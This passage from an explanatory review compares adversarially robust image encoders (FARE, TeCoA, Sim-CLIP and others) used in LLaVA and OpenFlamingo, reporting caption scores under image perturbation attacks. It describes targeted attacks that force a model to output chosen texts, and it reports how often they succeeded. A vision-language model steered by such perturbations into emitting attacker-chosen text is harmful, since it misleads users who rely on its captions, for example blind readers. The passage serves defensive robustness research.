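The maximum is over perturbations δ within the budget, and the minimum is over the parameters of the new encoder φ. Because the new encoder's features stay close to the original's, it can replace CLIP in LLaVA or OpenFlamingo without retraining the language model. Retraining the encoder took about 0.2% as much computation as training the original CLIP.

The table gives LLaVA-1.5's CIDEr scores on COCO under untargeted attacks. TeCoA is an earlier method that retrains the encoder with ImageNet labels.

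| Encoder | Training budget | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |

FARE makes the captions far more accurate under attack, though they still lose more than half their score at the larger budget. The measured benefit also depends on how strong the attack is. On 200 images, OpenFlamingo with the FARE encoder scored 55.6 under Schlarmann and Hein's older attack but only 21.7 under a stronger combination of attacks.

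Protection against targeted attacks was much more complete. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen texts, using 25 images and 10,000 steps for each. Every attack succeeded at both budgets with the original encoder, and none succeeded with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255.

In the paper's main examples, LLaVA still wrote fluent captions when targeted attacks failed to force their texts. With the TeCoA encoder, it captioned an attacked picture of a train "A yellow bus is parked at a gas station" and one of two horses "A black dog is standing in the snow". With the FARE encoder, it wrote "A yellow train is parked on the tracks" and "A horse is standing in the snow". These examples don't show what the model writes when an untargeted attack halves its score. FARE should make fluent errors more likely, because it keeps the features of an attacked image close to those of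 a real photograph, but the CIDEr scores cannot confirm this.

Robust encoders also introduce errors on unattacked images. On a test that asks whether particular objects are in a picture, LLaVA's F1 score fell from 84.5 with the original encoder to 76.3 with FARE trained at 4/255. The score reflects both missed and invented objects. A reader may be less likely to doubt a caption that mistakes a train for a bus than one about an armadillo.

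On LLaVA, captions produced with *VALD* were closer in meaning to human captions than those produced with FARE. Under the MF-ii attack, the similarity was 0.716 with *VALD*, 0.570 with FARE and 0.268 with no defense.

Later encoders have raised the scores further. *Sim-CLIP* (2024) reports up to 7.6 more CIDEr points on COCO than earlier robust encoders at a budget of 8/255. At the same budget, *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports an average of 1.8 points more than FARE and 8.0 more than TeCoA.

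Malik and colleagues got a much larger improvement by dropping the requirement that the new features stay close to CLIP's. They trained LLaVA to use encoders that had already learned to resist attacks by training on a very large set of images and captions. Under strong attacks, caption scores were an average of 28 points higher than with encoders like FARE. Training the whole model on attacked images added another 1.9 points, but it made a model with an ordinary encoder worse, even on clean images.

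*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also test their encoders in LLaVA-1.5 and score the captions with CIDEr, so they too leave open whether a blind reader could notice the remaining errors.
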